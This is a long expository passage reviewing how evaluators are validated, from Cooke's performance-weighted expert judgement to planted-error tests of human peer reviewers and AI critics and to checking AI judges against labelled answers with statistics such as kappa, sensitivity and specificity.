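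Clemen was the first to test whether the advantage held on questions that were not used to set the weights. He removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and used them to predict the missing answer. Weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, but a result at least that good would occur by chance about one time in five. Lin and Cheng extended this analysis and found that weighting was significantly better across 28 studies but not across 40.

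Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against weighting. When the analyst drops a question that an expert got badly wrong, that expert's score rises, and so does the expert's influence on the prediction for that question. In the example, dropping the beef question would raise B's statistical accuracy from 0.014 to 0.039 and B's weight in predicting the beef answer from 7% to about 18%. Colson and Cooke also point to large differences between Lin and Cheng's figures and those previously published for the same studies.

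To reduce the bias, Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of the calibration questions, test them on the other 20%, and average the results over every such split (45 splits for ten questions). Weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 when Cooke and colleagues added newer ones. If weighting made no difference, the chance of it doing better in 42 or more would be about two in ten million.

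This answers Clemen's question about the combined score, but users may not value statistical accuracy and narrow ranges equally. On the held-out questions, average statistical accuracy was 0.43 for the performance-weighted combinations and 0.54 for the equally weighted ones. The performance-weighted combinations scored higher overall because their ranges were narrower. Someone planning for a volcanic eruption might prefer wider ranges that miss less often, although 0.43 is not far below the 0.5 that a perfectly accurate assessor would average.

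For single best estimates, most of the improvement over averaging the experts' medians comes from combining their distributions rather than from weighting the experts. On the calibration questions, averaging the medians typically gave errors 1.65 times as large as those of the weighted combination and 1.46 times as large as those of the equally weighted combination. The equally weighted combination's errors were therefore only about 13% larger than the weighted combination's (1.65/1.46).

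Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the experts' scores were due to luck. They randomly shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel, which would make no difference if nobody was consistently better than anyone else. Scores differed much more between members in the real panels than in the shuffled ones, with significance levels of one in a million or smaller. An expert who does well on some calibration questions therefore tends to do well on others from the same session.

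All of these tests use questions whose answers the analyst already knows. Cross-validation shows that weights based on eight calibration questions work on two more, but it does not directly test them on the questions of interest, whose answers, as Colson and Cooke acknowledge, are rarely observed. Whether the weights work on those questions depends on how closely the calibration questions resemble them. A customer with a million photographs can pay specialists to label a random sample carefully, then use the results to estimate an annotator's accuracy on the rest. An analyst studying ice sheets cannot do this with questions about the next century, because their answers are not yet known. The calibration questions have to come from existing measurements, and an expert who knows the recent data well may still misjudge how the ice will behave under conditions that nobody has measured.

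## Planted errors as tests of human reviewers and AI critics

Each of Cooke's calibration questions has a single number as its answer. A referee's task is more open, because a paper can go wrong in many ways and nobody has a complete list of its faults. Testers therefore use planted errors, which are mistakes they insert into real work to see whether an evaluator finds them. Medical journals have tested human reviewers this way since the 1990s. Researchers now do the same with AI critics, which are AI models that search work for errors and describe them.

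### Building the test

The tester starts with papers that are as sound as possible. If a paper already contains a serious error, an evaluator might report that one and lose marks for missing the planted one. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, therefore used machine learning papers accepted by a leading conference. The papers should also be unfamiliar, because anyone who knows the original can spot the change by comparison. Xi and colleagues chose papers that appeared after most of their models' training data ended.

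The tester then decides what kinds of error to plant. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, used four types: misreported citations, inconsistent numbers, wrong mathematics, and general issues such as an abstract that contradicts the body. Each type came in subtle, clear and blatant versions. For example, one astrophysics paper reported that a new method was about 200 times faster and cut a computation from 13 hours to 4 minutes. The altered copy gave 6 minutes instead. A reader can catch this "clear" error by dividing 13 hours by 200, which gives 3.9 minutes. Xi and colleagues had an AI model extract each paper's main claims and then change the text, in several places if necessary, so that one of the claims no longer held. They did not give the model a list of error types.

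Planted errors need to be checked, because an edit can be recognizable as planted or leave the paper correct. In the astrophysics test, a program accepted an edit only if the original passage occurred exactly once, the edit left the citations unchanged, and the altered paper still compiled. These checks can't establish whether the new statement is false. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, used a second AI model to reject edits that looked like typos or did no damage, then read 40 of the remaining errors themselves. They judged that 33 were valid, two were not errors, and five were ambiguous.

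A careful tester also keeps a clean copy of each paper to measure how often the evaluator complains about unaltered text. Zubeldia and colleagues had every AI critic review one clean copy of each paper and three altered copies, each containing one error of each of four types. Across the altered copies, each type appeared once at each of three severities, for a total of 12 errors per paper. Spreading the errors out kept each copy closer to a normal paper than putting all 12 in one copy would have.

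Finally, someone has to compare each review with the list of planted errors and decide which ones the evaluator found. The share found is the evaluator's sensitivity. Someone also has to judge the evaluator's other complaints, since some may be false alarms and others may be natural errors that nobody knew about.

### Human reviewers

The *BMJ* ran a large planted-error test on its own reviewers. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes how the researchers took three published papers about ways of organising clinical work, a subject that reviewers from any branch of medicine could follow. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each paper. The reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study. Two researchers separately counted the major errors that each review identified,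 without knowing who had written it, and their counts agreed closely (0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). Two editors also rated the overall quality of the same reviews, but their agreement was only 0.65.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial that randomised 607 reviewers. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors planted in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Short training before the second paper helped reviewers find about one more error, but the gain was no longer clear by the third paper, some six months later. Some of the rise over the three papers may have come from weaker reviewers dropping out, since those who left after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed.

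In an earlier test at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, reviewers similarly missed about two thirds of the major errors in a fictitious manuscript, the same one the journal used to check its editors' ratings. According to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 68% of the reviewers failed to notice that the manuscript's conclusions did not follow from its results.

Averages hide large differences between reviewers. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review and predatory publishing, reports a standard deviation of 1.9 for the number of major errors that reviewers found in the *BMJ*'s first paper. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of finding each error, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.4. Luck would then account for 1.8 of the total variance of 3.6, so about half of the variation must come from lasting differences in skill,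 effort or willingness to write everything down.

Asking more reviewers helps, but less than an editor might hope. Reviewers missed 71% of the nine errors in the first paper on average. If the errors were equally hard to find, three reviewers drawn at random would all miss 0.71³, or 36%, and would find 5.7 errors between them. Some errors were easier than others, so three reviewers would find fewer than that, because their findings would overlap on the easy ones. Reviewers most often noticed that the researchers had assigned patients to treatments in a biased way, and were particularly likely to miss errors about the context of the study.

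A count of errors can also understate what reviewers noticed. On the second paper, untrained reviewers listed only 24% of the major errors, but 76% of them recommended rejection, which Schroter and colleagues considered the right verdict. A reviewer needs only one or two fatal flaws to reject a paper and may see no point in listing the rest. In a letter in *Times Higher Education*, a reviewer from another *BMJ* test described listing three fatal flaws, calling the paper unpublishable, and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list. None of the 300 reviewers in that test reported more than five of the eight planted errors.

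Early stopping doesn't explain all the misses. The reviewers in the *BMJ* trial who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop, yet they found fewer errors than the reviewers who recommended it. Fewer than 40% of them mentioned the biased assignment of patients, compared with more than 60% of those who recommended rejection.

The *BMJ* trial included no papers without planted errors, so nobody knows how often the same reviewers would have rejected a sound paper. This matters most when interpreting the effect of training. On the second paper, 92% of reviewers who had used a self-taught package recommended rejection, compared with 76% of untrained reviewers. Training may have made them better at recognising a bad paper or just harsher on every paper. The trained reviewers also listed more planted errors, so harshness is probably not the whole explanation.

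Whether reviewers find an error depends partly on the rest of the paper. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment by Emerson, Warme, Wolf and colleagues, in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals read one of two versions of a trial report. The versions differed only in whether the treatment had worked. Reviewers found more errors in the version with no difference between treatments, and rated the identical methods higher in the version with a positive result. A reviewer's score on planted errors may therefore overstate or understate how well they find errors in papers whose conclusions they welcome more or less than the test paper's.

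### AI critics and the difficulty of the errors

In 2024, OpenAI used planted errors to train and test an AI critic. Contractors inserted bugs into code that a model had written and described each bug, which gave the company faulty programs with known answers. More recent tests use whole research papers.

Testers can hardly avoid influencing the scores, because they decide how hard the planted errors are. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first version was useless because the errors were so basic that leading models found them at once. Litvak made them subtler over several rounds, partly by deleting text instead of changing it. On the final version, the best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30.

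Xi and colleagues designed their procedure to select errors that were hard to find. After a model planted an error in a paper, a fresh copy of the same model searched for it, and the researchers discarded any error the copy found. This and other checks removed 95% of the 9,154 errors written by OpenAI's GPT 5 and 68% of the 4,025 written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. From the remaining errors, the researchers assembled 713 altered papers with one error each. GPT 5 did best of the five models tested on this set. The planted error was among its ten most suspicious passages 39% of the time and was its top choice 9% of the time.

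| Test | Papers | How the testers controlled difficulty | Share of errors the best system found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | 713 altered copies, machine learning | Discarded errors that the inserting model could find | 39% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 24, in eight fields | Discarded edits that looked like typos | 72% |
| Litvak | 10, psychology | Replaced a first set that was too easy | 71% |
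| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15, astrophysics | Planted errors at three severities | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15, machine learning | Planted errors at three severities | 81% |

Xi and colleagues had removed most of the easy errors, so the first row does not mean that GPT 5 misses 61% of the errors in ordinary papers. Their filter also biases part of the comparison between models against GPT 5, because GPT 5's planted errors are ones it had already failed to find once. It still did best on that part, with 31% against 28% for the next model. Part of that 31% is due to scoring, which was more lenient in the final test than in the filter.

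Comparing systems on the same set of errors is more informative than looking at the absolute figures. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three leading models the same one-sentence request for a referee report. On the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. The gaps were about as wide on the machine learning papers. Newer models have since appeared, so this ranking may be out of date, but an editor who assumed that all AI reviews were equally good would have badly misjudged at least one of the three models.

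The instructions mattered almost as much as the model. A long prompt that told the critic what to check and how raised Gemini's score from 12% to 37% in astrophysics and from 11% to 51% in machine learning. The surrounding software can also help. Nguyen and colleagues tested OpenAIReview, a program from a University of Chicago lab that feeds a paper to a model passage by passage and keeps a running summary. GPT-5.5 found 60% of the planted errors with a single prompt and 72% with this program. Users therefore need to retest a critic after changing its prompt or software, as well as after a model update.

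Training a model on reviews did not guarantee that it could find errors. Zubeldia and colleagues' test included OpenReviewer-8B, a model trained on about 79,000 reviews from machine learning conferences. It found 1% of the errors in astrophysics and 2% in machine learning, its own field. It is far smaller than the leading models, which probably explains much of this failure.

### Severity and type of error

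Averaged over all the systems except two small models that found almost nothing, the shares of planted errors that Zubeldia and colleagues' critics found were:

| Type of error | Astrophysics: subtle | Clear | Blatant | Machine learning: subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 9% | 13% | 24% | 22% | 31% | 52% |
| Numbers | 54% | 59% | 72% | 57% | 70% | 71% |
| Mathematics | 47% | 40% | 59% | 55% | 59% | 64% |
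| General issues | 54% | 41% | 69% | 71% | 45% | 81% |

Blatant errors were the easiest to find in every row, but subtle ones were not always the hardest. Among general issues, a typical subtle error was "affect" for "effect", while a clear one might be a reference to preliminary checks that appear nowhere else in the paper. The critics found the spelling mistakes more often. The severity labels describe how much an error matters within its type, not how hard it is to notice. A total score gives both kinds of error the same weight, so the separate rows are more useful for choosing a critic to protect against serious mistakes.

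Misreported citations were the hardest type of error to catch, because a reader often has to open the cited paper to notice them. In one example, the altered copy changed a correctly quoted figure from an earlier study from 14.3% to 16.5%. Zubeldia and colleagues' own critic, Skepthical, downloads cited papers and checks the text's claims against them. It found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, and no other system found more than 27%. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could have downloaded the same papers but never did.

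Skepthical had no such advantage in machine learning, where it found 53% of the citation errors and several systems that relied on memory found 58% to 60%. A well-read person could reject 14 of the 45 machine learning errors without opening the cited paper, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics. That difference accounts for only about a quarter of the other models' higher scores in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues think the rest is because the models know the machine learning literature better. If a critic works from memory, its score on citations in one field is therefore a poor guide to its score in another.

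Categories with similar names in different tests can contain quite different errors. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, the best system found 85% of errors in experimental design or analysis and 83% of false claims, but only 47% of small changes to equations, such as a flipped sign or an altered subscript. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 found at least 74% of the mathematical errors with every prompt. These errors included formulas whose units made no sense, as well as small slips.

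Zubeldia and colleagues also checked whether a glaring error distracts AI critics from a smaller one in the same copy, the way a fatal flaw can lead a human reviewer to stop. They saw no sign of this. The critics found 47% of errors when the worst of the other errors in the copy was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant. But every altered copy had four errors, so the test can't show whether critics do better when there is only one to find.

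### Omissions and pooled reviews

Different critics find partly different errors. In Litvak's test, the best system found 71 of the 100 errors, but all the systems together found 93. Running the same model three times added nothing. The commercial service Refine.ink found 57 on its own, but it added more to the best model's total than any other system did. It costs about $50 a paper, compared with 30 cents for the best model. When Nguyen and colleagues ran six models inside OpenAIReview, the models together found 83% of the errors, compared with 72% for the best one.

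The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information. One of these deletions removed a paper's statement that its authors had registered their plans in advance and reported every measure, manipulation and exclusion. Without that statement, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

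If the eleven systems that Litvak ranks had missed errors independently, and every error had been equally hard, the chance of all eleven missing a given error would have been about one in 6,500. All eleven missed the same seven in a hundred errors, so they must share a weakness. An omission leaves text that reads normally, without the contradiction that an inserted mistake creates. To notice an omission, the critic has to know what a complete paper would contain and check for each item. In AbsenceBench, an experiment Litvak cites, models did badly at identifying deleted passages even when they had both the original and the edited document.

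Whether each deletion created an error is debatable. Many honest papers lack a statement about advance registration, and a reviewer who doesn't ask for one may be applying a looser standard. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would at least ask whether the authors had left out any measures. Testers can avoid this argument by deleting only what a published reporting standard requires.

Adding a critic to the pool can never reduce the number of planted errors found, but it adds comments that somebody must read, and a count of errors found doesn't measure that extra reading. Litvak's best system wrote 512 comments on ten papers, or about 51 per paper. If each planted error it found corresponds to one comment, about 44 comments per paper were about something else. The eleven systems together wrote more than 3,600 comments, many of them presumably duplicates.

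### False alarms on clean copies

Neither Litvak nor Nguyen and colleagues measured how many of the other comments were wrong. Xi and colleagues let each model flag only ten passages, so that none could succeed by objecting to every sentence. Counting only planted errors can also be unfair to brief critics. Reviewer3, a commercial service that gives authors a short list of priorities, came last in Litvak's test and found only 27% of the errors in the test by Nguyen and colleagues, but some authors may prefer its short list to 51 comments.

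Zubeldia and colleagues used their clean copies to count false alarms. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the definite errors reported in these copies were clearly false. The copies had no planted errors, but real papers also have natural errors, so many of the complaints were justified. A tester can use such copies to estimate the share of complaints that are wrong. A share below 10% does not imply a specificity above 90%, because specificity is how often a critic leaves a faultless paper alone, and a tester could measure that only on papers that someone has certified as faultless.

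Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable than the rest. Among the leading AI systems, 30% of mathematical complaints in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning were false, compared with 3% of complaints about general issues. Authors should therefore check the mathematical complaints in an AI review before changing any equations.

Counting false alarms can reverse a choice between two versions of a critic. GPT-5.5 found 69% of the astrophysics errors when prompted with a short checklist and 61% with the long instructions, so a tester who counted only planted errors would have chosen the checklist. But 17% of its complaints about clean copies were false with the checklist, compared with 3% with the long instructions.

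These false-alarm figures are less certain than the detection figures. An AI model first picked out the definite claims of error from each review, so the figures leave out vague complaints. Complaints that the AI judges found ambiguous counted towards the total but not as false, which lowers the rate. Zubeldia and colleagues also used Skepthical's own mathematics module to check mathematical complaints from all the systems. Some of Skepthical's complaints had already passed that module, which may have lowered its false-alarm rates of 3% and 4%.

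Nguyen and colleagues also collected votes from authors who used a public version of OpenAIReview, which showed them 27,587 comments. Users voted on 690 of these, 407 in favour and 283 against. An AI model sorted the downvoted comments by likely reason and classed 109 as false alarms and 49 as trivial. Because users voted on so few comments, these votes can't give a false-alarm rate for the whole set.

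### Errors in the answer key and in the matching

A planted-error test has known answers only if the planted errors are real. In Nguyen and colleagues' sample of 40, seven (17.5%) were invalid or ambiguous. The best system scored 71.6% on the whole test. If the same share of that test's errors is doubtful, the system found between 66% of the genuine errors (54.1/82.5, if it reported all the doubtful ones) and 87% (71.6/82.5, if it reported none of them). This range is wider than most of the gaps between good systems, though the uncertainty in the answer key affects them all at once. In *FLAWS*, human readers judged 110 of 118 planted errors valid.

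Matching reviews to planted errors is a second source of mistakes. The *BMJ* used two people for this, but AI critics write so much that testers usually give the job to another AI model. Studies also differ in what they count as a match. Xi and colleagues counted an error as found if the critic picked out a passage that contained it, even for the wrong reason. Nguyen and colleagues also required an AI judge to accept that the critic's explanation described the planted error. The same review could therefore score higher under the looser rule.

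Two of the teams compared AI matching with human judgement, and the AI was slightly too generous both times. In 253 cases where Xi and colleagues' two human annotators agreed, the annotators counted 63 errors as found and the automatic method counted 68. Zubeldia and colleagues used the majority verdict of three AI judges from different companies. On one paper, a team member repeated the work without seeing those verdicts and agreed with 127 of 132. In the other five, the AI judges had credited a critic with an error that the human thought it had missed, which raised the average score on that paper from 31% to 35%.

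Errors of this size could easily reorder critics a few points apart, but they would not change the comparison between a critic that finds 61% and one that finds 12%. Litvak only spot-checked the planted errors and the AI model's matching, which gives less protection against such mistakes, and warns readers not to take small differences seriously.

Matching a review to a planted error is easier for AI judges than deciding whether a complaint is false. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, the judges' votes on matching correlated with one another at 0.90 or higher, because the judges could compare each review with a description of the planted error. They had no such description for complaints about general issues in clean copies, where the correlations fell to between 0.32 and 0.58, and nobody compared those verdicts with a human's.

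### Qualities and errors outside the test

A tester can plant a false statement in a paper, but no edit to a paragraph will make the paper unoriginal or unimportant in a way that every competent reviewer must recognise. Zubeldia and colleagues leave out novelty, significance and the adequacy of the experiments for this reason. A critic could therefore find every planted error and still be unable to tell an editor whether a paper is worth publishing.

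Human reviewers seem to focus more than AI reviewers on a paper as a whole, including its novelty, and less on technical detail. Nguyen and colleagues compared the official human reviews of 70 machine learning papers with comments from three AI systems. People wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole. The AI systems wrote most of the comments about claims, experiments and mathematics. These papers had no planted errors, so the comparison doesn't show whose comments were correct.

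None of the planted-error tests gave people and AI systems the same papers, so their results can't be used to rank people against machines. The *BMJ*'s reviewers found about 30% of major errors and Litvak's best system found 71% of the errors in its test, but the errors were different too, and many of the *BMJ*'s reviewers may have stopped once they had enough to reject the paper.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried a test that needs no planted errors. They paired well-received papers with poorly received ones, judging reception by citations, conference decisions and reviewers' scores, and checked which paper in each pair got more comments from an AI critic. The best system made more comments on the poorly received paper in 83% of pairs. This test covers more of what makes a paper good than planted errors do, but it replaces known answers with the opinions of other reviewers and readers, who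 may have missed the same faults as the critic.

The hardest gap to close is errors that nobody thought to plant. Litvak drew up 62 categories of error from existing checklists, so the test would omit any kind of error that the checklists overlook. Planted errors may also differ from natural ones in difficulty and frequency. In three of the four recent tests, an AI model wrote the errors. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a model may choose mistakes that are easy for other AI models to notice, which would make AI critics look better than they are.

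Litvak's test shows that results can depend heavily on which errors the tester thinks of planting. Leading models looked almost perfect on the first version, and their weakness with omissions became visible only because Litvak thought of deleting text.

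## Checking AI judges against labelled answers

An AI judge usually returns only a verdict, such as pass or fail, or a choice between two answers, while an AI critic writes a report. A tester can therefore compare the judge's verdicts with known answers without matching written complaints to planted errors. The tester collects outputs like those the judge will evaluate in use, gets a correct label for each, usually from people, and counts how often the judge's verdicts match the labels.

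Suppose people have labelled 100 answers and found 10 of them faulty. The judge also flags 10 answers, but only five of those are faulty:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Sound answers | 5 | 85 | 90 |

The judge's accuracy is 90%. Its false-pass rate, the share of faulty answers it passes, is 50% (one minus its sensitivity). Its false-fail rate, the share of sound answers it flags, is 5.6% (one minus its specificity). A developer who relied on this judge to keep faulty answers from users would let half of them through, which the accuracy figure does not show.

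### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement to expect if each rater gave verdicts at random in their usual proportions. In the example, the people and the judge each call 10% of answers faulty, so *p*ₑ is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A judge that passed everything would have the same accuracy but a kappa of zero.

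Real judges show similar gaps. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about half the cases. An average can also hide low agreement on some criteria. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three AI judges assessed replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Their average kappa against the human consensus was 0.66, but the kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

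Raw agreement and kappa are comparable only if they cover the same items. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI judges on three public sets, including MT-Bench, where people chose the better of two answers or called a tie. The judge with the highest kappa on MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 85% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.51. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement, but its raw agreement figure leaves out every comparison that people called a tie. If the three labels were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. A kappa of 0.51 would correspond to about 67% agreement, so most of the gap probably comes from leaving out the ties.

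Kappa also depends on how common faults are. A judge that catches 90% of faulty items and passes 95% of sound ones gets a kappa of 0.85 if half the items are faulty, but 0.61 if only 5% are. Its false-pass and false-fail rates are the same in both cases, so they are more useful than kappa to someone who plans to use the judge on a different set of items.

### Reliable judges that are wrong

A judge is reliable if it repeats its verdict when it sees the same case again, and valid if its verdicts follow the quality it is supposed to assess. Qwen 3 8B, a small model that Norman and colleagues tested, is reliable but not very valid. Its agreement with itself across repeated runs was 0.992, where 1 is perfect. But when it saw each pair of answers in both orders, it chose the first answer at a rate 19 percentage points away from the 50% that an unbiased judge would average. On JudgeBench, where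 one answer in each pair is objectively correct, it chose the right answer 64.5% of the time (a kappa of 0.29).

Several judges can also be wrong together. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) took majority votes among panels of 5 to 17 AI judges on five public datasets, and the majority disagreed with the label on 19% to 37% of items. Their method for finding risky items without labels helped, but the majority was still wrong on 6% to 24% of the half it rated safest. Someone could use the method to choose items for people to review, but would still need labels to learn how many errors remain in the rest.

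In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both properties by making small edits to scientific claims. Some edits changed only the format, tone or word order. Others made the claim go further than its evidence, for example by dropping "may" or extending a finding from one place to all places. Three people decided which edits changed how much a claim asserted. On average, the seven judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 32% of the edits that should have mattered. They changed it on 45% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier (such as "some" to "all") and 21% of those that removed a hedge.

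Most of these judges were small or cheap models, and the best of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56% of the important edits. The researchers also set each judge's cutoff so that the judge flagged at most 10% of the harmless edits. A looser cutoff would have caught more overclaiming but produced more false alarms.

### Statistics that need no labels

Labels are expensive, so a tester may want to assess a judge with statistics that don't need them. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) examines three such statistics, which come from the theory behind school and licensing exams. Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims that it might contain. Zhu decided which claims went into each answer, so the correct verdicts had no labelling errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each claim was present and gave usable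 verdicts for 180 of the answers.

The first statistic, KR-20, measures how far the items on a test go together, so that a person who gets one right tends to get the others right. It was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the correct ones. Anyone who read 0.52 as the judge's reliability would have given a perfect judge the same low mark. In its standardised form, the statistic is

*K*ρ / (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ),

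where *K* is the number of checklist items and ρ is the average correlation between them. Here *K* was 10 and ρ was 0.098, which gives 0.52. The correlation was low because each answer contained a random selection of claims. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers vary more in quality.

The other two statistics can be mistaken for the chance that a pass-or-fail decision is right. With pass marks of four to seven claims, 90% to 96% of the judge's decisions were right. The dependability index, which depends on how far scores lie from the pass mark, ranged from 0.52 to 0.74. Livingston–Lewis accuracy, which treats the ten claims as a sample from a larger set, ranged from 0.75 to 0.88. Zhu also calculated both on the correct verdicts, where the true accuracy is 100%, and got only 0.54 to 0.68 for the dependability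 index and 0.75 to 0.85 for Livingston–Lewis accuracy.

Comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct ones showed that it accepted 10.4% of the claims that were missing from the answers but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, so a pass mark based on its scores would let too many answers through. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a tester could start by rewriting those. Zhu used only one judge and artificial answers, so these error rates may not apply elsewhere, but the problem with the formulas is the same for any judge.

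### Errors and shortcuts in the labels

Wrong labels distort a judge's score most when faults are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items are faulty, and labellers mark all 50 as faulty, along with 2% of the 950 sound items. The set then has 69 items labelled faulty. A perfect judge flags only the 50 real faults, so its measured sensitivity is 72%.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces wrong labels to three common sources: the rule that generated the test items, errors copied from older test sets, and questions with no single best answer. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) audited 24 test sets for harmful or unwanted AI behaviour and found defects that change the label in eight. One of these is meant to detect sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but it labels any incorrect answer as sycophantic. A small model got 44 of 50 questions from this set wrong even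 when the user had expressed no opinion.

Auditors often look for wrong labels by finding the ones AI models disagree with, but the models may be wrong instead. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined 998 cybersecurity questions on which at least half the models chose the same answer and the label gave a different one. The label was wrong in 238 cases and right in 653. The number of labels judged wrong can also depend on which model or models check them. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) flagged 450 pairs of AI answers as suspicious in a public dataset of human preferences. One AI model judged 191 of the labels wrong, but only 118 were judged wrong by at least two of three models, and 38 by all three.

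Even correct labels can be too easy to guess. Chen and colleagues trained simple programs that saw only surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting, and so could not assess quality. On the four of their five audited public sets that contain pairs of answers, the programs picked the preferred answer 55% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. RewardBench's developers made the better answer no longer than the worse one, to stop judges from scoring well by preferring long answers. As a result, always choosing the shorter answer in that set is right on 59.7% of the pairs.

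The 67% was on MT-Bench, where the judges that Norman and colleagues tested agreed with people on 79% to 85% of comparisons without ties. Those judges must be using more than the surface features that the programs could exploit, but they beat the programs by only 12 to 18 points. Part of the 67% may also reflect real preferences, because people may like answers of a certain length or layout. If testers report such a baseline next to the judge's score, readers can see how much of the score requires any judgement.

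### Checking one requirement at a time

Many developers give the judge a rubric, a list of separate requirements, instead of asking for one overall verdict. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, which tests how well judges check these requirements. Each of its 2,458 cases pairs one AI output with one yes-or-no requirement, such as whether a coding assistant kept its hidden instructions secret. The outputs are research reports that average about 7,000 tokens (pieces of words) and records of coding work that average about 49,000. Two groups of people labelled every case independently and agreed on 90.4% (a kappa of 0.81). The researchers settled the disagreements by going back to the evidence. The labelling took about 500 hours in all.

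The main score is balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a judge that passed everything would score 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on research reports, at 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored highest on coding, at 89.4%. The annotators' original labels scored 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels. The best judges were therefore about as accurate as the annotators, even though the comparison favours the annotators, whose own labels went into the answer key. Peng and colleagues had removed the roughly 6% of requirements that were ambiguous or impossible to verify, so the results cover only clear ones.

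Judges with similar scores made different mistakes. On coding, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict and treated optional steps as required, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On average, the errors of any two of these three judges overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding.

As with AI critics, the way a developer runs a judge affects its accuracy, so the judge needs a new test whenever its settings change. When Peng and colleagues asked about four or five requirements at once, every judge they tried did worse on coding, often by more than ten points. Telling the judges to be strict raised one model's coding score by 11.8 points and lowered another's by 9.2. Majority votes over repeated runs helped, but almost all the gain came from the first three to five votes, because more votes can't remove a mistake that the judge makes every time.

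*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) describes MBABench-2.0, a benchmark that asks AI agents to build financial models from scratch. An AI judge checks the results on 109 criteria, such as whether one labelled cell controls all the dates. The researchers tested this judge in two ways. First, for each criterion, they made one spreadsheet that met it and one that clearly broke it, and ran the judge three times on each. Second, they compared the judge's grades with experts' grades on 12 real attempts by AI agents.

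| Test | Verdicts | Accuracy | Violations missed | Satisfied criteria flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made examples | 654 | 98.2% | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Real attempts | 1,152 | 96.4% | 11.1% | 1.8% |

The judge's accuracy was less than two points lower on real attempts than on the hand-made examples, but it missed violations more than three times as often. The accuracy figures are close because violations were less common in real work. Half the hand-made examples contained one, while the error rates imply that only about 19% of the verdicts on real attempts concerned one. At that proportion, the judge's error rates on the hand-made examples would have given an accuracy of 99.1%, so its overall error rate on real attempts was about four times what a tester would have expected from those examples.

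Poeltl and colleagues allow a spreadsheet a few violations before it fails, so that a perfect spreadsheet rarely fails because of the judge's false alarms. Violations that the judge misses raise the agents' pass rates, so the researchers treat those rates, 16% for the best agent, as upper bounds.

### Correcting for a judge's known errors

Developers often use a judge to estimate what share of a model's answers are faulty. The share that the judge flags is usually wrong, because it leaves out the faults that the judge missed and includes sound answers that it flagged. If *f* is the flagged rate, *s* the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *p* the true fault rate, then

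*f* = *sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*).

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

true fault rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

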